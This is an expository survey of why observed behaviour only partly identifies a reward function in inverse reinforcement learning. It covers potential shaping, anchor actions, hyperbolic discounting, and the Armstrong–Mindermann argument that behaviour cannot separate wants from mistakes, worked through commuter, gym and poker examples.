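Several of these methods work only if the observer already knows some of the rewards. More data would not remove this requirement, because the reward is only partially identified even when the observer knows the whole policy and has the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate describe a model's ambiguity by grouping together all reward functions that lead to the same policy under that model. Behaviour can reveal which group contains the true reward, but not which reward in the group is the true one. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same answer to the observer's question.

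For example, a commuter can go to work by bus or by bicycle. Cycling is tiring and has a reward of −1, while sitting on the bus has a reward of 0. Cycling always gets the commuter to work on time, and the bus does so on 90% of days. Being on time brings a further reward of 3, being late brings 0, and the process then ends. It lasts only two steps, so the example leaves out discounting. Taking the bus has an expected total reward of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and cycling has a total reward of −1 + 3 = 2. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models agree here because the commuter makes only one choice. With a temperature of 1, both predict that the commuter takes the bus on 67% of days.

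### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves rewards between earlier and later steps. It assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the state of being on time has a potential of 3 and every other state has a potential of 0, the commuter gets the 3 for any journey that ends on time, instead of for being on time once at work. The total reward for every possible morning stays the same. In general, the potential added at the end of one step cancels the potential subtracted at the start of the next, so the return of every trajectory changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The difference in expected return between any two policies therefore stays the same.

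Redistribution over next states changes how an action's reward depends on the next state but keeps the average reward the same. After the shaping above, taking the bus has a reward of 3 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, which averages 2.7. A reward of 0 if it is on time and 27 if it is late also averages 2.7. The observer therefore can't tell a commuter who wants to be on time from one who takes the bus hoping to be late. Redistribution can also give any reward to a transition that never happens.

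Positive scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards, for example, gives cycling a reward of −2 and being on time a reward of 6. The bus is still better than the bicycle, by 1.4 instead of 0.7.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. The result assumes that the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed.

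### What each model leaves undetermined

Under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, the relative frequencies of two actions in a state give the difference between their Q-values. They don't show whether one state is better than another, because lowering every Q-value in a state by the same amount leaves the choice probabilities there unchanged. Potential shaping lowers the Q-values in each state by $\Phi(s)$, and redistribution does not affect them. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that these two changes account for all the ambiguity of both models, a result that Skalse and Abate restate.

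Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The commuter has four rewards, for the bus, the bicycle, being on time and being late, but the policy contains only one number, the 67%. That leaves three numbers free, one for each state.

An observer who knows the temperature can recover the scale of the rewards despite this ambiguity. If the rewards doubled, the commuter would take the bus on 80% of days instead of 67%. But if the temperature doubled too, the figure would still be 67%, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't recover the scale.

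Since shaping and redistribution both preserve the ranking of policies, a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy reveals the complete ranking. An optimal policy reveals much less. If a commuter can only take the bus or cycle, knowing which is better determines the ranking. If a taxi is also available, an optimal commuter who always takes the bus doesn't reveal whether they would rather cycle or take the taxi. A Boltzmann-rational commuter who cycles on 30% of days and takes a taxi on 10% reveals that they prefer cycling. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour can fail to determine the ranking in every decision process except those with a single state and two actions, such as the choice between bus and bicycle.

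They describe the ambiguity of optimality as follows. Choose any number $\psi(s)$ for the value of each state, then choose any rewards that satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\bigl(R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma \psi(s')\bigr) \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that were optimal and strict inequality for the rest. The new rewards have the same optimal policies as the old ones. The inequality puts no limit on how bad the other actions are, so the taxi could be slightly worse than the bus or a thousand times worse. Even this much assumes that the observer sees every optimal action. If the bus and the bicycle were equally good and the commuter always happened to take the bus, the observer would not learn that cycling was optimal too.

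A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than a perfect one, because the model specifies exactly how the frequency of a mistake depends on how much value it loses. The observer has to measure that frequency, which can take a great deal of data. In the gym example, with a discount factor of 0.9, buying a membership is worth 8.9 more than going home, and exercising is worth 11 more to a member than going home. A Boltzmann-rational person with a temperature of 1 would decline the membership about once in 7,300 visits and, as a member, would skip exercise about once in 60,000, so they would look optimal in a realistic sample.

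### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

An observer who only wants a reward function that fits can write one down at once:

$$\hat R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This is the score that adversarial methods produce before they split it into a reward and a shaping term. To check that it fits under the maximum causal entropy model with a temperature of 1, put it into the soft Bellman equation:

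$$\hat V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\Bigl( \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V(s') \Bigr).$$

If $\hat V$ is zero everywhere, the right-hand side is the logarithm of the sum of the choice probabilities, which is $\log 1 = 0$. So $\hat V = 0$ is the solution, the Q-values are $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and the predicted policy is $\pi$.

For the commuter, this gives rewards of −0.40 for the bus, −1.10 for cycling, and 0 for being on time or late. Three steps turn the true rewards into these. Shaping moves the reward for being on time into the journey. Redistribution then replaces the reward for the bus with its average of 2.7. Finally, shaping again subtracts 3.10, the soft value of being at home, from the rewards for both the bus and cycling.

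If the bus company cuts its service so that the bus is on time on only 40% of days, the bus is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the real commuter and cycling is still worth 2, so they take the bus on 31% of days. The log-policy reward still predicts 67%, because $\hat V = 0$ solves the equation above whatever the transition probabilities are. It assigns value to taking the bus for its own sake, so it predicts no better than a record of how often the commuter took the bus.

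Rawat and Rust use this reward to show that a perfect fit to behaviour does not guarantee correct predictions in a new environment. A Boltzmann policy reveals a ranking under the old timetable, which may differ from the ranking under a new one.

Some predictions are the same under every candidate reward function. If the fare goes up by an amount worth 1 unit of reward, each candidate's reward for the bus falls by 1, and the candidates still differ only by shaping and redistribution. All of them, including the log-policy reward, predict that the commuter will now take the bus on 43% of days. The fare is an easy case because changing it doesn't affect the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) on which predictions remain determined when the reward is not.

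### Knowing one reward in every state

The usual remedy in economics is to assume that the observer knows the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. Rawat and Rust trace this assumption to Hotz and Miller (1993) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). It supplies one number per state, which is exactly as many as the policy leaves undetermined.

With a temperature of 1, the logarithm of a choice probability equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing $a_s$ for the anchor action in state $s$ and rearranging gives

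$$V(s) = R(s,a_s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a_s)\, V(s') - \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

The only unknown here is $V$, and there is one linear equation for each state, so the observer can solve for the value of every state. The Q-value of each other action is then $V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s)$, and subtracting the expected value of the next state gives that action's reward.

Suppose the observer of the commuter knows that being on time is worth 3, being late is worth 0 and cycling is worth −1. The value of being at home is then −1 + 3 + 1.10 = 3.10. The bus has a Q-value of 3.10 − 0.40 = 2.7, all of which comes from the chance of being on time, so the reward for taking the bus itself is 0.

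Researchers often don't know the anchor rewards and set them to zero for convenience. If we do that here for cycling and both ways of arriving, the bus gets a reward of 0.7. The model still reproduces the 67% exactly, but it also predicts 67% after the service is cut. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. It is most believable when one action clearly ends the decision process, as when a reader abandons a serial, and much less believable for being late to work, where the reward is part of what the observer wants to find out.

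An alternative attributed to van der Laan and colleagues replaces the anchor action with an anchor policy. The observer needs to know a rule for mixing actions that gives an average reward of zero in each state. This also provides one equation per state, but the assumption that the average is zero still needs justification.

### Watching the same person in two environments

The cut in the bus service spoilt the log-policy reward's prediction, but it also gives an observer who watches the commuter afterwards some of the missing information. Let $x$ be the reward for the bus minus the reward for cycling, and let $y$ be the value of being on time rather than late. The logarithm of the odds of taking the bus is 0.7 before the cut and −0.8 after it. A bus passenger is on time 10 percentage points less often than a cyclist at first, and 60 points less often later, so

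$$x - 0.1y = 0.7, \qquad x - 0.6y = -0.8.$$

The solution is $y = 3$ and $x = 1$, which matches the true rewards. The observer still can't detect an amount added to both ways of travelling, or to both ways of arriving. Such an amount doesn't affect any choice, since every morning includes one journey and one arrival.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind in 2021. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities are different enough. Two candidate rewards that both fit in the first environment differ by shaping with some potential $h_1$, and if they also fit in the second, they differ by shaping there with some potential $h_2$. When the reward depends only on the state and action, this requires

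$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \tau_1(s' \mid s,a)\, h_1(s') - h_1(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s,a)\, h_2(s') - h_2(s)$$

for every state and action. A constant potential always satisfies this. The environments are different enough if nothing else does. A new timetable under which the bus is still on time on 90% of days would add nothing.

Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a related condition under which the inferred reward correctly predicts behaviour in new environments, even though the observer has not fully determined it. The transition probabilities in the observed environments must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others.

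These results assume that the observer knows the whole policy in each environment, that the person's wants stay the same across environments, and that the person knows how the environment has changed. Commuters who had not noticed the worse service would still take the bus on 67% of days. The two equations would then give $y = 0$, and the observer would conclude that the commuters did not care about being late.

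### Choosing the environments

An observer who can set up the environments can look for the most informative ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method with a guarantee. The observer has a fixed list of environments, such as several arrangements of objects on a robot's workbench, and in each round chooses one in which to watch the demonstrator. The observer tries to infer a reward function that leads to good policies in every environment on the list, and the result is judged by the environment where it does worst. The demonstrator follows a maximum causal entropy policy with a temperature the observer knows, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

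The method measures how much each environment can reveal by computing how strongly the demonstrator's policy there would respond to a small change in the reward weights. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate that aspect of the reward when the response is large, but no number of demonstrations will help when it is zero. The response is zero for potential shaping and for changes to the reward in a state that nobody can reach.

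The observer begins by going through the list in turn, since choosing well requires a rough idea of the reward. After this warm-up, the observer always picks the environment that would reveal most about the aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of the order of

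$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can reveal between them, and $d_\star$ reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The bound requires the warm-up to take no more than half the rounds, and it stops improving if there are too many demonstrations per round. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. In an environment that isn't on the list, there may be a further loss from aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

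In one experiment, Villin and colleagues showed the observer 100 demonstrations in ten randomly generated environments of 20 states, some much more alike than others, and then tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.14 with the two-phase method, 0.20 when the observer took the environments in turn, and 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. Inferring a reward from one environment was therefore worse than copying the demonstrator's behaviour from it, which gave 0.20. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference.

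Skipping the warm-up worked best, with a loss of 0.13, although the proof requires one. The difference was larger in a test with 100 random mazes, in which the demonstrator looked for three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, the method did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. With no goal to reach, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that no open square was better than another.

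Villin and colleagues also give a bound for demonstrators who are slightly mistaken. If the demonstrator's behaviour loses at most $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ in each listed environment, the inferred reward loses at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ on top of the usual bound. More demonstrations do not remove this extra loss. If the demonstrator's temperature differs from the one the observer assumes, the extra loss grows with the square of the relative error in the inverse temperature, so a 10% error adds a quarter as much loss as a 20% error.

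"Slightly" has a narrow meaning here. The bound applies only if the demonstrator acts in every environment exactly as a correctly modelled agent with a single nearby reward function would. This includes somebody who is a little wrong about the goal, but it may exclude somebody who plans badly, because a planning error can look like different rewards in different environments.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

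Another approach is to accept a set of possible rewards and try to make it small. Kim and colleagues assume only a limit on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible policy. In the commuting example, suppose one person always takes the bus and loses nothing by it, while another with the same preferences always cycles and loses at most 1. The bus rider's behaviour then implies that the bus is at least as good as the bicycle, and the cyclist's implies that it is better by no more than 1. This range includes the true difference of 0.7, but it would not if the observer had set the cyclist's limit at 0.5.

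Each demonstrator adds one linear constraint, so the observer can search the set by linear programming. A new demonstrator will certainly shrink the set if they spend enough time on states and actions nobody else has tried, and if their limit is small enough relative to that time. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can shrink towards the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires that every badly wrong reward function would break at least one demonstrator's limit, and that the limits are nearly exact.

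They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the inferred reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy method improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. It had to account for the combined behaviour of all the demonstrators, who left most portals unused most of the time, so it inferred that they wanted to take the long way round.

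The constraints can never rule out a constant reward function, because it makes every policy optimal. To get a useful answer, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function in the set that most favours the demonstrators over some policy known to be poor. Like Ng and Russell's margin rule, this selects one answer, but the behaviour does not show that it is the right one. The limits are also hard to find out. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up, so the limits become adjustable settings rather than facts about the demonstrators.

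### Discounting that is not exponential

All the results on shaping above assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, so that each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. The general form of hyperbolic discounting is

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1+kt},$$

where $k$ is a positive number that measures impatience. With $k = 1$, as in the gym example, the first step of delay halves the value of a reward, while the third reduces it by only a quarter. Experiments on people and other animals suggest that this describes them better than exponential discounting does.

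Hyperbolic discounting also lets people change their minds without learning anything new. The plan to join the gym and exercise was worth 1 at the start, but exercising was worth −1 to somebody who had just joined. By then, the weight of the effort had doubled, from 1/2 to 1, while that of the benefits had increased only by half, from 1/3 to 1/2. Under exponential discounting, both weights would have grown in the same proportion, and the person would have kept to the plan. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955.

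"Optimal" therefore no longer has a single meaning. Skalse and Abate, in their 2025 paper on discounting, define three kinds of policy that all reduce to the ordinary optimal policy when discounting is exponential:

- A resolute person makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it. They buy the membership and exercise.
- A naive person makes a new plan at every step and expects to keep to it. They buy the membership and then go home.
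- A sophisticated person knows that they will change their mind. They foresee that they would pay 1 for a membership they would never use, so they go home at once.

Each has a Boltzmann version, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value as that person calculates it. With a temperature of 1, the resolute person buys a membership 73% of the time and, as a member, exercises 88% of the time. For the naive person, the figures are 73% and 27%, and for the sophisticated person they are 27% and 27%. (These figures include the discount on the immediate reward after the first step, which the published formula for the resolute version leaves out.) Skalse and Abate do not try to determine which version is closest to real people. Their results apply to processes that are certain to end, because hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that the total weighted reward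 over an endless process can be infinite.

The Boltzmann policies of naive and sophisticated people leave the same kind of ambiguity as before. Two reward functions give the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. There is no longer a simple formula for these changes in reward, but an observer can find them by working backwards from the end of the process. The resolute policy is harder to analyse because it can depend on elapsed time as well as the state, and Skalse and Abate leave its exact ambiguity as an open problem.

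### Why the best policy can stay hidden

With exponential discounting, a Boltzmann policy reveals the optimal policy along with the rest of the ranking, but time-inconsistent behaviour may not. Suppose an adviser wants to tell the gym-goer what would be best if they discounted exponentially, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the true rewards, the best choice is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9.

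Now consider a different set of rewards:

| Step | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Go home as a member | 0 | −30 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

Under the alternative rewards, the person likes signing up but dislikes both exercising and going home as a member. For a hyperbolic discounter, exercising as a member is worth −46 + 15 = −31 and going home is worth −30, so the difference is −1, as it was under the true rewards. At the start, a naive person values buying at 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1. A sophisticated person expects to go home after buying, and so values it at 14 − 30/2 = −1. Both values also match those under the true rewards. The alternative therefore gives the same choice probabilities in every state for both the naive and the sophisticated person. With a discount factor of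 0.9, however, exercising is worth −46 + 27 = −19 to a member and buying is worth 14 − 0.9 × 19 = −3.1, so the best course is to go home without joining.

The alternative reward function subtracts 30 from both of a member's options and adds 15 to the reward for joining. A hyperbolic discounter gives the next step half the weight of the present one, so the loss counts as 15 and cancels the gain. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts as 27, so the two changes don't cancel. Potential shaping also makes changes that cancel for an exponential discounter, but there the demonstrator and the adviser use the same discount factor, so the changes cancel for both.

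Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises whenever the weight that the demonstrator gives to the next step differs from the adviser's discount factor, in any process where at least one action affects which state comes next. For any true reward function, there is then another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under the adviser's discounting. Other rewards can still mislead an adviser whose discount factor is 0.5, which matches the first hyperbolic weight, even though this adviser would recommend going home at once under both sets of rewards in the table. With 1 for buying, −4 for exercising, 6 for the benefits and 0 for going home, a naive person behaves as they would under the true rewards, but the adviser would recommend buying a membership. Skalse and Abate show that unless the two ways of discounting agree over every delay that can occur, there are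 environments in which the problem arises whatever the true rewards are. The same holds for predictions about anybody who discounts differently from the demonstrator, such as a person who ignores everything more than a few steps ahead.

Anchor actions can still help. Suppose the observer knows that the gym-goer is naive, that going home has a reward of 0 and that the benefits have a reward of 30. Members exercise 27% of the time, so exercising must be worth 1 less than going home. The discounted benefits are worth 15 at that point, so the reward for exercising must be −1 − 15 = −16. At the start, discounting makes the exercise worth −8 and the benefits worth 10, so the rest of the plan is worth 2. People buy a membership 73% of the time, which makes buying worth 1, so the membership must have a reward of 1 − 2 = −1.

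## Theory: why behaviour cannot settle the reward and the behavioural model together

The anchor actions in the gym example gave the right rewards because the observer already knew that the gym-goer was a naive hyperbolic discounter. An observer who doesn't know how a person makes decisions has to infer two things from a single policy $\pi$: the behavioural model $f$ and the reward function $R$. Any pair that satisfies

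$$f(R) = \pi$$

explains the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the policy then puts no restriction on the reward at all.

### Any reward fits any policy

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, let $f$ be the behavioural model that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Then $f(R) = \pi$, so the policy is compatible with every reward function. Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, because they show that no method can succeed without assumptions about the problem.

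An agent that would act the same way whatever it wanted is implausible, but many other pairs of reward function and behavioural model also fit the behaviour. Suppose the gym-goer always buys a membership and, as a member, always goes home. The table gives five explanations and the person's best course of action under each, assuming a discount factor of 0.9.

| Behavioural model | Reward function | Best course |
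|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits, 0 for going home | Buy and exercise |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Buy and go home |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Go home without buying |
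| Follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | All are equally good |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter who seeks the lowest return | 1 for buying, 16 for exercising, −30 for the benefits, 0 for going home | Buy and go home |

Watching the person at other gyms or with other prices would not help. Watching the commuter under two bus timetables helped only because the observer knew how the commuter made choices. Without that knowledge, the same proof applies, because the observer can treat all the environments as parts of one large environment.

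A helper who can't rule out any of these explanations risks harming the person. The first and last rows have exactly opposite rewards. Under the first, buying and exercising is worth 8.9, going home at once is worth 0, and buying and then going home is worth −1. Under the last, the values are −8.9, 0 and 1. Persuading the person to buy and exercise loses nothing compared with the best course if the first row is right, but loses 9.9 if the last row is right. Persuading them to go home at once loses 8.9 if the first row is right and 1 if the last is. Whatever the helper persuades them to do, the two losses add up to 9.9, so one of them is at least 4.95.

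Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward function.

### Whether simplicity helps

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. To find out whether this would help, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They call the middle three pairs in the table degenerate. In each of these, one half of the pair contains nothing specific to the person. Three steps show that such pairs are almost as short as any pair can be:

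1. One extra instruction, "apply $f$ to $R$", turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy. So $K(\pi) \le K(f,R) + c_1$, where $c_1$ is the length of that instruction.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For example, the reward function in the second row needs only "return 1 if the policy takes this action, and 0 otherwise", and its behavioural model only has to find the largest of a few numbers. So the degenerate pair has a complexity of at most $K(\pi) + c_2$.
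3. The degenerate pair is therefore at most $c_1 + c_2$ longer than any other pair that fits, including the shortest.

The lengths depend on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which these extra instructions are short.

A similar argument applies to the first and last rows. An instruction to find the smallest number is as short as one to find the largest, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to prefer the right reward function to its exact opposite.

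Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would not help, because a behavioural model that ignores the reward and always follows the same policy takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the behavioural model and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a pair that uses the second row's explanation in half of the states and the fourth row's in the rest.

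However, a simplicity prior could still favour the intended pair if the degenerate pairs are only almost as short. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit of length, so if the intended pair were the shortest and a degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, the intended pair would be about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the intended pair to be substantially longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give three reasons.

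The first reason is that the intended pair has to specify how large every bias is in every situation. In experiments on anchoring, people offered more for a product when the last digits of their social security number were high. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since their agents either never make a mistake or make the largest possible one at every step. The second reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people differed over which choices between certain gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The intended pair would therefore contain information about whoever is judging the behaviour, as well as about the behaviour. The third reason is that people have studied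 human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

The intended pair is complicated for these reasons, but so is the shortest description of human behaviour. Suppose the gym-goer is a naive hyperbolic discounter, and the observer knows what they would do at a thousand prices. The shortest program for these choices probably calculates hyperbolic discounts, because a list of a thousand choices would be longer. A degenerate pair would have to contain the same calculation, plus instructions for relabelling the result as a reward, so it would be slightly longer than the intended pair. A pair can also contain more information than the policy without being longer. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe determine what would have happened in other circumstances, which a list of actual events does not, yet they may be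 the shortest way to generate that list.

The conjecture could still be true, because a brain may have no separate parts for wants and for mistakes. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might then be in terms of neurons and habits, and the observer would have to decide which parts of that description to call a reward.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex. Many of our values follow from others. For example, someone who wants to stay healthy will usually want a flu vaccination. A short list of basic wants might therefore generate a long list of others, which would make the intended reward function shorter than it looks. But the step from health to vaccination assumes that people want the means to their ends, which is an assumption about the behavioural model.

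NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, published reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem, which closely resembles the one by Everitt and colleagues, and considered the simplicity result the main contribution. The same reviewer pointed out that this result means little if the extra instructions are long, and asked for an upper limit on their length, which the final version does not give. Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without data from people.

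### What counts as a mistake

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without using description length. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this easy version of the problem was far from solved.

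A more accurate model is always better for imitating a person, but a perfectly accurate model of the gym-goer would also buy a membership and not use it. An observer who wants to help the gym-goer do better has to decide which actions were mistakes. The table doesn't contain this information, because a short-sighted person who wants to be fit and a person who likes paying for unused memberships have identical tables. Training a model to predict behaviour more accurately therefore can't teach it to separate good decisions from bad ones. This is why Christiano calls the model of people's errors "the main affair".

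The table includes what people would say if asked. The gym-goer might say they wish they had exercised, but the observer still has to decide whether they mean it or are only saying what they think others want to hear.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work well in narrow areas such as driving. Drivers nearly always want to reach their destination and usually do, so the choice of error model makes little difference. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. A principled search for what the brain optimises probably wouldn't help, because the most likely answer is reproductive success, which is not what most people want.

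### Knowledge from outside the policy

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour.

An observer can learn something about how a person plans from tasks where the observer already knows the reward. If the gym-goer plays a game for money and usually wins, they are evidently not trying to get the worst result, at least in games. To apply this to the gym, the observer has to assume that the person plans the same way there, as Shah and colleagues assume across their tasks.

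Another source is knowledge of how agents come to exist. A commenter on *reward learning summary*, Armstrong's post summarising the argument, proposes scoring each behavioural model by the average reward it would earn across many randomly chosen reward functions. The observer would then treat higher-scoring models as more probable, since evolution favours agents that are good at getting what they want. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions whose rewards are each drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1. An agent that picks the better action earns 1/3 on average, an agent that ignores the rewards earns 0, and an agent that picks the worse action earns −1/3.

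This would count against agents that ignore their rewards or seek the worst result. But a perfect planner gets the highest score, and it will reproduce any policy if it gets a reward of 1 for each thing the person actually does. The observer would then conclude that the gym-goer wants exactly what they get. To avoid this, the observer must also treat such reward functions as improbable and decide how strongly to weigh that against the possibility that people plan badly.

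An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker in which Alice has a full house. Of the 990 hands her opponent Bob could hold, only one, a pair of tens, would beat her. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the better hand wins the money. Her call fits two explanations with exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will lose.

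If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell from her code which explanation is right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. If Alice is human, the observer would have to know which brain activity represents her chance of winning. In practice, most people would watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this relies on many unstated assumptions about people.

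### Normative assumptions

Armstrong's solution is to state such assumptions openly. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong gives that name to assumptions that distinguish between pairs of reward and behavioural model that produce the same policy. One is that people who express regret mean it. If the gym-goer says they shouldn't have wasted the money, this assumption rules out the explanation that they enjoy paying for memberships they don't use.

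But people also lie and deceive themselves. An observer could train a program to recognise unreliable statements, but people would have to label the training examples, and their labels could be unreliable for the same reasons.

Armstrong uses anchoring to show how much people rely on such judgements. In the usual experiment, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In a hypothetical second version, they offer more after the seller compliments them and less after the seller insults them, and in a third, this exchange is broadcast to the world. Even if the offers changed by the same amount each time, Armstrong would call the effect of the random number a bias and the response to public insults or compliments perfectly rational, with the private version somewhere in between. The verdicts differ because we think people have good reason to care about public humiliation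 but not about random numbers.

A commenter on the post makes a similar point about circular preferences. Someone who will always pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A can lose any amount of money. This is a standard example of irrationality, but the person might enjoy swapping things and be paying for that enjoyment, as people do when they go to the cinema every week and end up with nothing they can sell.

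Armstrong suggests that people first decide which of their emotions and stories about themselves are important, then train an AI system to recognise them. The system would use these emotions and stories to interpret what people say about their values. Armstrong admits that this is vague and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in people's values in different ways. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a more detailed version, which starts from simple preferences for one thing over another, each tied to the person's picture of the situation at the time. It then combines these preferences into a single function, beginning with people's preferences about their own preferences.

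The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, considers defining a person's reward function by its role in learning. The reward function would then be the person's innate tendency to treat certain things, such as food and injury, as good or bad when learning what to value. Psychologists and neuroscientists could study it using evidence other than the person's choices. But this definition would leave out things people have to learn to value, such as ice cream and books, so it would not describe everything a person wants. The brain may also have several learning systems with different reward functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether reward functions can represent human preferences at all. If they can't, some of the observer's questions may have no right answer.

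### Wants and beliefs

The two explanations of Alice's call differ both in what she wants and in what she believes about Bob's hand. This ambiguity is common, because an odd choice can come from an unusual preference or a false belief.

Suppose an observer of the commuter knows that the reward for taking the bus is 1 higher than for cycling, and that the temperature is 1. The observer doesn't know how much the commuter minds being late or how punctual they think the bus is. Let $y$ again be the value of being on time rather than late, and let $q$ be the commuter's own estimate of the probability that the bus will be on time. Cycling is always on time, so the logarithm of the odds of taking the bus is $1 - (1-q)y$. The commuter takes the bus on 67% of days, which makes this 0.7, so

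$$(1-q)\,y = 0.3.$$

The behaviour determines only the product of $y$ and the probability the commuter assigns to the bus not being on time, which here is 0.3. The behaviour therefore fits a commuter with $y = 3$ who thinks the bus is on time 90% of the time, one with $y = 0.6$ who thinks it is on time half the time, and one with $y = 30$ who thinks it is on time 99% of the time.

The observer could tell these commuters apart by changing what they believe. If the bus company published figures showing that 90% of its buses are on time, and everyone believed them, the commuter with $y = 0.6$ would take the bus on 72% of days and the one with $y = 30$ on 12%.

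Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, so they would take $q$ to be the true figure of 0.9 and infer that $y$ is 3. If the commuter thinks the bus is late half the time, the observer's estimate of how much they mind being late will be five times too high. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, while the beliefs about transition probabilities contain 270. If observers know the reward instead, they may be able to infer the beliefs, as economists have done for tennis players.

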